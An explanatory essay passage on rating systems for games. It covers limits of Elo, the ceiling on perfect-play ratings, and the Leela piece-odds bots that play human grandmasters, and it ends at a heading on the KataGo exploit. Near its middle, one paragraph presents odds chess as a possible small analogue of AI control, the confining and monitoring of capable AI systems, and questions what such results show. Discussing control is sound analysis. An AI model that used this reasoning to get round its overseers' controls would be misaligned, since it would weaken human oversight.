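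A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* describes a more radical method called WILO, for "wins/losses", in which the players replay every drawn game until somebody wins. Gaps on this scale don't shrink when the engines get more time. However, a WILO gap gives the odds that one player wins first, regardless of how long that takes, so it measures something different from an Elo gap.

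### How high could a chess rating go?

If two perfect players would always draw, there must be some limit to how far a perfect player can be ahead of a very good one. Regan works out such a limit in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from his seminar. He calls a way of playing "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. The engine could manage this by drawing half its games and losing the rest. From the Elo formula, a 75% score for the opponent means a gap of

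400 × log10(0.75 / 0.25) = 191 points

so nobody could be more than about 191 points better than a top-class engine. Regan thinks it plausible that the best current engines are top-class when they have two hours for a game plus 30 seconds per move. He rounds the limit to 200 points, which puts the highest possible rating no higher than the 3,800s, and suggests 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

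The calculation is simple, and nearly all the doubt concerns the assumption that an engine could score 25% against the best possible opponent. If it could score only 10%, the limit would be 382 points above the engine's rating. Today's engines draw with each other so often that 25% looks modest, but they are not the toughest possible opponents. An opponent that knew exactly how Stockfish chooses its moves could steer towards positions where Stockfish goes wrong. Regan therefore requires the engine to vary its moves a little at random. Nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent, and in Go, otherwise weak programs have beaten very strong ones by exploiting their blind spots.

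The limit also depends on the starting rating. Adding 191 points to Stockfish 17.1's blitz rating of 3,792 gives 3,983, while adding them to its rating of roughly 3,600 in longer games gives about 3,790. The engine's play against a perfect opponent may well differ between blitz and slow chess too. The rating of perfect play therefore has to refer to a particular rating list, just as Stockfish's does.

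Regan has also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from human games. He uses an engine to measure how often players choose its preferred move and how large their mistakes are on average. Both measures improve roughly in a straight line as ratings rise, so extending the line to 100% agreement or zero error gives an estimate. The estimates vary widely. Full agreement gives a rating above 5,000, but this is the wrong target, since major engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time in his analysis. Zero error gives 3,193 with a straight line fitted to games from the second half of 2024, and near 3,500 with a curve fitted to games from January 2025. Blitz games from a weekly online event give over 4,600 on that site's own scale, which Regan thinks may correspond to about 3,800 after corrections for fast play and the site's higher ratings.

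A figure of 3,193 for perfect play can't be right if it is on anything like the same scale as Stockfish's rating. The problem comes from the engine that checks the moves, which Regan runs with limited time and depth to get through many games. At those settings its strength is about 3,100 to 3,200, so it misses mistakes that only a stronger player would see and may count a better move as an error. Regan warns that any estimate above 3,100 from these data needs support from other evidence. The same caution applies to any measure of skill that compares a player's choices with those of a weaker judge.

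Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, reaches a similar figure less formally. He believes that chess is a draw with best play and that a player rated about 4,000 could hold the draw against anyone. But draws between perfect players show only that they are equally strong. Their rating advantage over other players depends on how often those players make mistakes, and Friedel's 4,000 is his own estimate of where that puts them.

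### Ratings and computing power

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how ratings grow with computation all the way up to perfect play, using the board game Hex on boards small enough to make this possible. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns entirely by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and had the copies for each board size play one another, with 1,024 games for every pair.

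Jones also had an unusually good anchor, because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set its rating to zero and gave weaker players negative ratings. On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of training computation stayed flat near the level of random play, then climbed steadily, and then flattened out at zero. During the climb, ten times as much computation added about 500 points. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

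A slope of 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation means about 150 points for each doubling, so a player with twice the computation has an expected score of 70%. Jones describes this as winning about two thirds of the time, and compares it with a game of chance in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. The game follows the Bradley–Terry model with computation as the player's strength, which gives a slope of exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase. Jones's slope of 500 is a little steeper, so in Hex the odds of winning grow slightly faster than the ratio of computation. He treats the resemblance as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

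Computation can also help during a game, by letting the program examine more possible continuations before it moves. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that a program with ten times as much training needed only about one fifteenth as much search during play to keep the same rating. We therefore can't tell from a rating how much of a program's strength comes from training and how much from search during play.

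Top chess engines can gain much less from extra computation than Hex programs do. Kominek had Stockfish 11 play itself, with one side examining about 537 million positions per move and the other half as many. The side with more computation won 122 games, lost 39 and drew 487. Doubling the computation therefore added 45 Elo points, with a standard error of about 7, compared with about 150 points in Hex. Part of this difference arises because three quarters of the chess games were draws, which bring the two sides' scores closer together and so shrink the rating gap.

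An earlier experiment by Kominek, from January 2023, shows how easily such curves can mislead. He first had several versions of Stockfish play a large tournament, with each version examining up to 262,144 positions per move. Above that level, each version played only against copies of itself with more or less computation. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 and were still rising, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600. Kominek is sure that Stockfish 15.1 would crush Stockfish 10 if both had the same large amount of computation, yet the ratings put the old versions hundreds of points ahead of the new ones.

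Version 12 was the first to judge positions with a small neural network instead of handwritten rules. Kominek found that from then on, the engine could always secure draws from some starting positions, even against a copy with more computation, which capped the rating gaps between copies. Older versions kept beating copies with less computation, so the gaps between them stayed large and added up to a huge total. Kominek concluded that testers should connect different engines through as many games as possible at every level, because errors from poor links can be much larger than the published margins of error. Those margins account for luck in the games played, but not for uncertainty about how engines that never met would perform against each other.

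### Go, and language models that play chess

In Go, the published gap between people and machines is even larger. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind rated its program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the earlier AlphaGo Master, which had just beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0, at 4,858. Independent ratings put Ke at a little under 3,700, so subtraction suggests that AlphaGo Zero was about 1,500 points better and would lose to him once in several thousand games.

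There is direct evidence for only part of that distance. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which corresponds to 363 points and is fairly close to the published gap of 327. To place its programs on the same scale as people, DeepMind relied on earlier versions' matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. The human end of the scale therefore depends on a handful of games, and most of the rest depends on games between related programs. Draws are also extremely rare in Go under the usual rules, so they don't narrow the rating gaps as they do in chess. We can't tell from AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 and Stockfish's 3,792 which program is further ahead of people in general skill.

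Researchers can give chess ratings to general language models, the systems behind chatbots, by having them play engines of known strength. The result depends heavily on which scale is used to rate the engines. A program that picks its moves at random has a rating of 0 on the Computer Chess Index and 446 in Lichess blitz, and the weakest of the three Stockfish bots described above has 1,427 on one scale and 1,685 on the other. A language model that played evenly against this bot could therefore get two ratings 258 points apart for the same play. Testers also have to decide what happens when a language model attempts an illegal move, which ordinary engines don't do. If an illegal move loses the game, the rating measures both how well the model keeps track of the board and how well it chooses moves. If the model may try again, or gets a list of legal moves to choose from, its rating can be considerably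 higher.

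## How large a handicap a rating gap can overcome

All the gaps described so far refer to games that start level. In odds chess, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. If the missing pieces cost that player H rating points, the expected score becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400))

and the two sides are level when H equals the gap D. Odds games therefore offer a way to study gaps that are too large to measure in level games: remove pieces until the weaker side scores 50%. The difficulty is that H isn't a fixed price. The same missing knight has cost engines very different amounts, depending on how they play and how long the human has to think.

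### Komodo against Smerdon

On 10 and 11 April 2020, the engine Komodo, then world computer champion, played six games without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* (Kaufman, 2020) gives Smerdon's FIDE ratings as 2,508 in slow chess and 2,562 in rapid. Smerdon won 5–1. *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* (Doggers) reports that about 75% of predictions before the match favoured Komodo, including those of many grandmasters.

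Smerdon blundered in the opening of the first game and won the other five, mostly by trading pieces and winning the endgame with his extra piece. In the last game, the pawns locked together. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that this "sucked" the tactics out of the position and left Komodo no chance to use its strengths.

Smerdon's 5–1 score corresponds to a 280-point lead over Komodo, with a standard error of about 190 points because they played only six games. If Komodo was 900 points better on equal terms, which is only a rough guess, giving up the knight lowered its performance by about 1,180 points.

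### The Leela odds bots

In November 2023 the developers of Leela Chess Zero, the neural-network engine, put a version on Lichess that plays without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* estimated its strength at about 2,600 in games of 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. Bots with larger handicaps followed. By early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* had these estimates for rapid games:

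| Missing material | Estimated rapid strength |
|---|---|
| Knight | 2,630 FIDE |
| Rook | 2,300 to 2,500 FIDE |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | 2,250 Lichess |
| Queen | 1,800 Lichess |

In March 2024 David Navara beat the knight-odds bot 7–3 in its first match against an elite grandmaster. The developers then trained a network specifically for odds play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 15–3 in an unofficial match at the time control Smerdon had used. In December it beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. Liang's rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

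In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former United States champion rated 2,473, won an eight-game match 4.5–3.5 with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds a move. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by keeping the position closed, and later repeated moves to draw games he was ahead in. The score may therefore understate how much the extra knight helped him.

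In fast games, even the best players had little chance. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 to the Leela bot at knight odds, with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games. A few weeks later Nakamura lost again, 9.5–4.5, at rook odds. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

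Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the bot gave up its queen for a knight. A $300 prize would go to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2,700, won it with an overall score of 20–14. In March 2026 the developers opened a second challenge, with the bot missing both knights.

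The table converts the main results into rating gaps, which are negative where the human did better. It includes a rook-odds tournament in Jerusalem, covered below.

| Date | Opponent | Bot's handicap | Time for the human | Bot's score | Bot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Smerdon | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 1–5 | −280 |
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 | −147 |
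| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 | +280 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | +130 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 | −44 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 | +338 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | +130 |
| November 2025 | Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 | +155 |
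| Early 2026 | Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 | −62 |

Navara and Liang were about equally strong and faced the same handicap, yet the bot's result improved by 277 points between their matches. The samples are small, but the developers attribute the improvement to the new network.

### Thinking time as part of the handicap

Liang won none of his ten games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, but scored 2.5–1.5 in the four slower games. Extra time mainly helps the human, since the bot moves quickly whatever the time control. A player who is a piece ahead can use the extra time to look for traps and find safe exchanges.

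The best evidence on slow games comes from a tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, where strong club players and masters had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. They played for prize money and in person, which ruled out cheating. In 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Against players with an average FIDE rating of 2,166, that score gives a performance rating of 2,321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this with 59 blitz games at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, in which the bot performed at 2,909. The difference is almost 600 points, somewhat more than the usual estimate of about 500 for how much slow play improves quality.

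That comparison involves very different opponents. Many of the Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23 and probably better than their ratings, which would make the bot's performance look too low. The bot's results also tend to improve against stronger players, because it often allows an early draw by repetition when it is still far behind. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

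The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2,400 for a fair match at rook odds at this speed, and about 2,600 at knight odds. The tournament provides little support for the knight-odds estimate, since the bot played only two games at those odds and won both. Kaufman thought that knight odds would be about even for Nakamura at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move.

A simple exchange rate between material and rating points doesn't work well either. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* suggests about 70 Elo points per point of material, with a knight worth 3. At that rate, queen odds and queen-for-knight odds should be about 210 Elo points apart, because they differ by one knight. But the same article puts the gap between the two older bots that play at these odds at over 400.

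### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

An ordinary engine looks for the move that works best against the strongest reply. This method works poorly for an engine that starts a knight down, because almost every move loses against perfect play. To win, it has to play moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly.

The first Leela bots relied on a setting called contempt, which uses the rating difference between the players when the engine estimates its chances of a win, draw or loss. The 2023 knight-odds bot used ratings of 3,300 for itself and 2,800 for its opponent. This makes the engine favor positions with many pieces and many chances to go wrong over simple ones.

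The developers made the next improvement by training a Leela network to play without a piece against another network that imitated human play. The two never swapped roles, so the Leela network learned how a strong player plays when behind and how people tend to respond. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the team used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for various networks, and starting from an existing strong network kept the number manageable.

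The longer an ordinary engine searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. It therefore abandons a trap once it finds the refutation, even if hardly any human would find it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) fixes this by limiting how far the search refines the opponent's replies. The engine searches those replies normally for a small number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each has received. From then on it samples replies in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be, while it continues to improve its own moves.

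Suppose a trap wins against a natural-looking reply but loses against a hidden one, and the natural reply has received 70% of the visits when the search freezes them. The search will keep estimating the trap's chance of success at roughly 70%, while an ordinary search would eventually estimate it at close to zero.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
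|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, extra computation made the bot weaker after a certain point, although it normally makes an engine stronger. If we treat the percentages as expected scores, the advantage of search-contempt at 800 positions is about 160 Elo points, close to the 150 or so that Joshi says the bots gained against people online.

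These methods can't make up for a missing knight against an equally strong engine. Under the convention in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), an advantage of about one pawn gives White a 50% chance of winning. A knight is worth about three pawns, so an engine playing without one should nearly always lose. Lichess shows the bot retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, and comments that an equally strong opponent would probably punish the move.

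Kaufman and a forum member disagreed somewhat about how far the style depends on human weakness. The forum member thought it would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman replied that avoiding even exchanges is right against anyone, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his tests the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, and he expected a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines. Even so, a rating earned in odds games against people is a poor guide to how the bot would do against an engine with the same handicap.

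### What the Lichess games add

By December 2025 the bots had played over a million games on Lichess, including about 106,000 by LeelaPieceOdds, which gives larger handicaps, from two knights up to a queen and two rooks. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts a large sample of this bot's games by handicap, time control and the human's Lichess rating. For each handicap, the human's chance of winning tends to rise with their rating. The author then estimated the rating at which the chances are equal by fitting a logistic curve:

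ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × rating

Here p is the human's chance of winning, and a and b are fitted to the games. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the midpoint is −a/b. Suppose players rated 1,600 win 30% of their games at some handicap and players rated 2,000 win 60%. The curve through these points crosses 50% at about 1,870, which is the bot's estimated rating at that handicap.

In this invented example, a 400-point increase multiplies the human's odds by 3.5, whereas under the Elo formula it would multiply them by ten. A fit that estimates b from the data can allow for such differences. But if few players are strong enough to win half their games, the midpoint lies beyond most of the data and must be extrapolated. The author warned that this had inflated the estimates for the smallest handicaps, and guessed that all the estimates were too high by a couple of hundred points.

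*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives two reasons the record might overstate the bot's strength. The first is that people who start winning consistently tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested and play on. If two players have the same rating, and one wins 70% of 10 games while the other wins 30% of 40, their average success rate is 50%. But together they win only 19 of 50 games, or 38%, which would make the bot look about 85 points stronger. The second reason is that people tend to copy the bot's fast play, so they play worse than they do against other humans.

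A single player can also distort the data. One person who played more than a thousand games produced a spike among players rated 1,400 to 1,499 at the largest handicap.

### Skill against a head start

According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a human needs nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against its queen-odds bot, which starts without its most valuable piece. Winning with an extra rook is also harder than it sounds. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat the bot at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players with 90% to 92% lost. Many people expect a large enough structural advantage to outweigh a difference in intelligence, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing the bot to add nuance to that intuition.

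Smerdon's and Benjamin's wins support the opposite reading, that a big enough head start still decides the game. A reader of the Lichess analysis who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life also beat the bot, after about nine attempts, when it played without its knights and bishops. The reader explained that once enough pieces are gone, the bot has so few possible moves that a human can check each one for danger.

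The two readings are compatible, because a large enough handicap will cancel any finite rating gap. They differ over which real contests resemble a game at knight odds and which resemble one where the stronger side has almost no pieces. The analysis describes odds chess as a possible "tiny analogue" of AI control, in which developers confine and monitor capable AI systems while using them for research. But its author's doubts about control don't depend on how capable a superintelligence would be, so the chess results do little to settle those doubts.

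Chess also protects the weaker side in ways that other contests may not. The bot can't hide a piece, change the rules or take an extra turn. The human knows from the start exactly how large the advantage is and how to use it, by exchanging pieces. But most of the bots' games are fast, so people make more mistakes than they would if they could take an hour over a decision or ask a colleague to check it.

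## When one number per player is not enough in two-player games

The Leela odds bots learned to exploit mistakes that people make, so their strength depends on whether the opponent is a person or another engine. Elo can't represent this because it gives each player a single number and predicts the results between two players from only the gap between their numbers, whatever their styles.

One rating per player is enough only if results are additive, meaning that the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. A weaker condition is transitivity, which requires only that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Every additive game is transitive, because two positive gaps have a positive sum. But a transitive game may not be additive, and then Elo can forecast poorly even though the players have a clear order.

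### Cycles and inconsistent margins

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game that isn't transitive. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors, and each pair plays equally often. Each player wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo then predicts 50% for every game, although the result of each one is certain.

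Elo gaps can fail to add up even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. A is the best player and C the worst. The 55% score corresponds to a gap of 35 points and the 52% score to a gap of 14, so A should be 49 points ahead of C and win 57% of their games. The 90% that A actually wins corresponds to a gap of 382 points.

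If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings put A 122 points above B, and B 99 points above C. These ratings predict 67% for A against B, 64% for B against C, and 78% for A against C. Each prediction is wrong by about 12 percentage points.

There is a simple test for additivity. Convert each pair's results into a gap and add up the gaps around a loop:

gap(A, B) + gap(B, C) + gap(C, A) = 0

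Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce all the win rates only if, for every three players A, B and C, the rating gaps implied by the win rates of A against B, B against C and C against A add up to zero. In Lanctot's example, they add up to 35 + 14 − 382, or −333 points. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each favourite wins only 75% of the time, they add up to about 570 points.

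Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) studies games in which A beats both B and C slightly more often than not, while B almost always beats C. Suppose A wins 55% of games against each of the others, B wins 95% against C, and each pair plays 100 games. A wins 110 games in total and B wins 140. Elo ratings are fitted so that each player's predicted total wins match the actual total, so B is rated about 77 points higher than A. Elo therefore predicts that A will win 39% of games against B, although A actually wins 55%.

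More generally, let γ be A's win rate against each of B and C, and let δ be B's win rate against C. B has more wins than A when (1 − γ) + δ > 2γ, or δ > 3γ − 1. If γ is 55%, B overtakes A in the ratings by beating C more than 65% of the time. If γ is at least two thirds, B can't overtake A.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

When a game is not additive, ratings can also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) studies long series of games in which each pair's win rate and frequency of play stay fixed. If games link all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which nobody's rating is expected to rise or fall. Unless the game is additive, changing how often each pair plays can change these ratings.

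Their proof considers schedules with just enough games to link everyone. The ratings then fit each scheduled pair perfectly and ignore every other pair. Applied to Lanctot's example, this gives very different gaps from the same three win rates:

| Pair that never plays | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pairs play equally often) | 122 | 99 | 221 |
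| A and C | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| A and B | 368 | 14 | 382 |
| B and C | 35 | 347 | 382 |

A's measured lead over B can be 35 points or 368, depending only on the schedule. Playing more games on the same schedule doesn't remove this dependence, because it only brings the ratings closer to the values for that schedule. If there is a cycle, the schedule can also give the higher rating to the player who would usually lose. In the 75% version of rock-paper-scissors, if scissors plays paper and paper plays rock, but rock and scissors never meet, scissors ends up 382 points above rock, even though rock would beat it three times out of four.

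Many competitions pair players with similar ratings because evenly matched games are more interesting. The pairings then change as the ratings change, and without additivity the ratings may never settle.

Adding near-copies of a player has a similar effect because more of the games are then played in that player's style. In Lanctot's example, Elo's forecast for A against C falls from 78% with one B to about 63% with ten copies of B. Nearly all of A's and C's games are then against copies of B, so the ratings mostly reflect those games and A's 90% win rate against C has little influence. As more copies are added, the forecast would approach 57%.

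Copies of a player can also create a ranking where none should exist. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The three players deserve equal ratings. Adding a second copy of C gives B an extra opponent it usually beats and A an extra opponent it usually loses to. When all pairs play equally often, fitted Elo ratings then put B 179 points above A and make B a 74% favourite in a pairing that A wins 99% of the time. This is a practical problem in AI research, where developers often save many versions of one system and can't easily tell which ones play differently.

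*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a similar conflict in a tournament among ten trained AI teams. Agent B had the highest Elo rating, 1,084, and agent A had the fifth highest, 1,016, so B was the favourite. Yet A won or drew 59.7% of their games. That figure counts draws the same as wins, which weakens this evidence. If more than about 19% of the games were draws, A scored less than half the points.

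### Giving each player more numbers

One way to repair Elo is to record more about each player. Bertrand and colleagues use two numbers, which they call strength (u) and consistency (v). When the consistencies are positive, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B)))

The stronger player is always the favourite, but how strongly they are favoured also depends on both players' consistency. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If everyone has a consistency of 1, the formula becomes the Elo model in natural units.

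This is enough to fix the example in which A beats everyone 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. The following values fit all three win rates:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.083 |
| B | 1 | 2.43 |
| C | 0 | 1.21 |

A is the strongest player but very inconsistent, so A's games are always close. For A against B, the size of the exponent is 0.083 × 2.43 × 1 = 0.20, which gives a win probability of 55%. For B against C, the size is 2.43 × 1.21 × 1 = 2.94, which gives 95%.

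Bertrand and colleagues also applied their method to 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. When they used only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted model was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. These results support a ranking of strong chess players, but they don't show that the gaps between them are additive.

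Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, from Balduzzi and colleagues, can describe cycles as well as rankings. In its simplest form, each player has an ordinary rating r and two extra numbers, x and y. The gap between A and B becomes

G = r_A − r_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B)

and the usual Elo formula converts G into a probability. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of G, so the two players' chances still add up to 1. Further pairs of extra numbers can describe more complicated patterns.

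The extra numbers produce a cycle when rock, scissors and paper have equal ratings and (x, y) values of (14.8, 0), (−7.4, 12.9) and (−7.4, −12.9), respectively. For rock against scissors, G is 14.8 × 12.9 − 0 × (−7.4), or 191 points, which makes rock a 75% favourite. The same calculation gives scissors a 75% chance against paper, and paper the same chance against rock. The three points are evenly spaced around a circle, and each strategy is favoured over the next one along.

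Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo on results from seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo forecast | mElo forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
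| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while mElo predicted the right one in all three. mElo should fit the same results better because it has three numbers per player instead of one, but the errors it corrected were large.

mElo gives up the single scale. G still converts to a probability, but each pair of players has its own G, and these values don't add up along a chain. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 points ahead of C, we can't tell how A will do against C without knowing all three players' extra numbers. Estimating these also requires results against a variety of opponents. Lanctot and colleagues add that copies of a player can still distort mElo ratings.

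### Rankings that copies can't distort

Balduzzi and colleagues designed a second method, Nash averaging, to deal with copies. It scores players against a carefully chosen mixture of opponents instead of the whole pool. Imagine two managers who each secretly pick a player to represent them, possibly at random. A manager's payoff is their player's measured gap over the other manager's player. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a way of picking that no rival choice can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads the choice most evenly. A's score is then

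Nash average of A = sum over opponents j of p_j × gap(A, j)

where p_j is the probability of picking opponent j. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy has a probability of one third and everybody scores zero. If somebody adds a second copy of scissors, the two copies get one sixth each, and all the scores remain zero.

Nash averaging puts all the weight on a player who beats all the others. In Lanctot's example, A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. A's Nash average is 0, B's is −35 and C's is −382. These numbers correctly describe how B and C do against A, but the 347-point difference between B and C is useless for predicting their games against each other. A gap in Nash averages therefore doesn't generally convert to a win probability.

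The equilibrium can also change abruptly. Suppose A and C are equal and both beat B. Nash averaging gives A and C half the weight each. If A gains even a slight edge over C, all the weight moves to A, and B's and C's scores depend only on their games against A. With a limited number of games, luck could easily cause this change.

Nash averaging can weight tasks as well as players. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, the human baseline tied for first with the best AI agents of the time. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited AI agents and too few that tested specifically human skills. Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging can discard most tasks, because it gives weight to the ones that are hardest for the agents. It also requires comparable scores across tasks, and its results can change a lot with the choice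 of agents. Balduzzi's team acknowledged related limits, including that evaluators lose control over which tasks matter.

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating evaluation as an election. Each task or game is a voter that ranks the players, and a voting rule combines the rankings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) explains that for Atari, each of 57 games becomes a vote that orders the agents by their average scores, so evaluators don't need to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another.

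Suppose A, B and C compete in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C wins a majority against each opponent, which makes C the Condorcet winner. But if we treat each comparison as a game, A and C both win six out of ten, so Elo gives them the same rating. A voting rule that always selects a Condorcet winner would put C first.

Some elections have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle. Lanctot's team favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which returns probabilities instead of a single winner. For each pair of players, it counts the votes preferring one to the other and takes the difference:

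M(A, B) = votes for A over B − votes for B over A

It then finds the probabilities that do at least as well as any alternative in a game with these margins as payoffs. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, while players in a cycle share the probability. To rank all the players, the evaluator removes the winners and repeats the calculation with the rest. Adding near-copies of a player doesn't change which other players win. The evaluator can still give important tasks more votes.

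Maximal lotteries resemble Nash averaging, but they use vote margins instead of Elo gaps. Because the votes are rankings, winning a task by one point counts the same as winning by a thousand. The final result is an ordered list of groups, with no distances between them that convert to probabilities. Elo remains popular partly because it provides such distances, and people now use it for language models ranked by votes as well as for games.

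### Why strong play may be more orderly

Cycles would matter less if they mostly involved weak or middling players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that this is the case in many games people enjoy. They represent all possible ways to play a game as a spinning top, with stronger play higher up. The width at each height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. It is narrow at the top because few strategies are nearly unbeatable, and at the bottom because few lose to almost everything. Most cycles lie in the middle, where there are many styles of play and each has its own weaknesses.

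Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long games contain enormous cycles. In their construction, players use their first moves as a code to identify their strategies. Once both players have recognised the other's strategy, they look up which one is supposed to win and play accordingly. If each player can send n bits of information before either loses the chance to win, there can be 2^n such strategies, with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. A sensible player would not use these strategies, because they require losing on purpose to some opponents.

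To look for the spinning top in practice, they sampled roughly 1,000 computer players for each of a range of games, including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into groups by finding a Nash equilibrium, removing its players and repeating. A large group meant that it took many players to cover one another's weaknesses. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny 3×3 board, the groups were largest in the middle of the sequence and smaller at both ends.

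Other games don't fit the pattern, such as Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. In Blotto, the groups kept getting larger at higher skill levels. The best players have to be unpredictable, since any fixed division has a counter.

If the spinning-top picture is right, Elo should predict games better among the strongest chess or Go players than among those in the middle. The strong chess players studied by Bertrand and colleagues fit this expectation, since their results formed a clear order. However, the narrow tip means only that cycles are rarer among strong players. Rarer cycles don't make rating gaps additive, so one number can still fail to describe the margins between these players. The evidence also comes from players who were mostly trying to play well in general, and an opponent built to defeat one particular player might behave very differently.

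### The KataGo exploit

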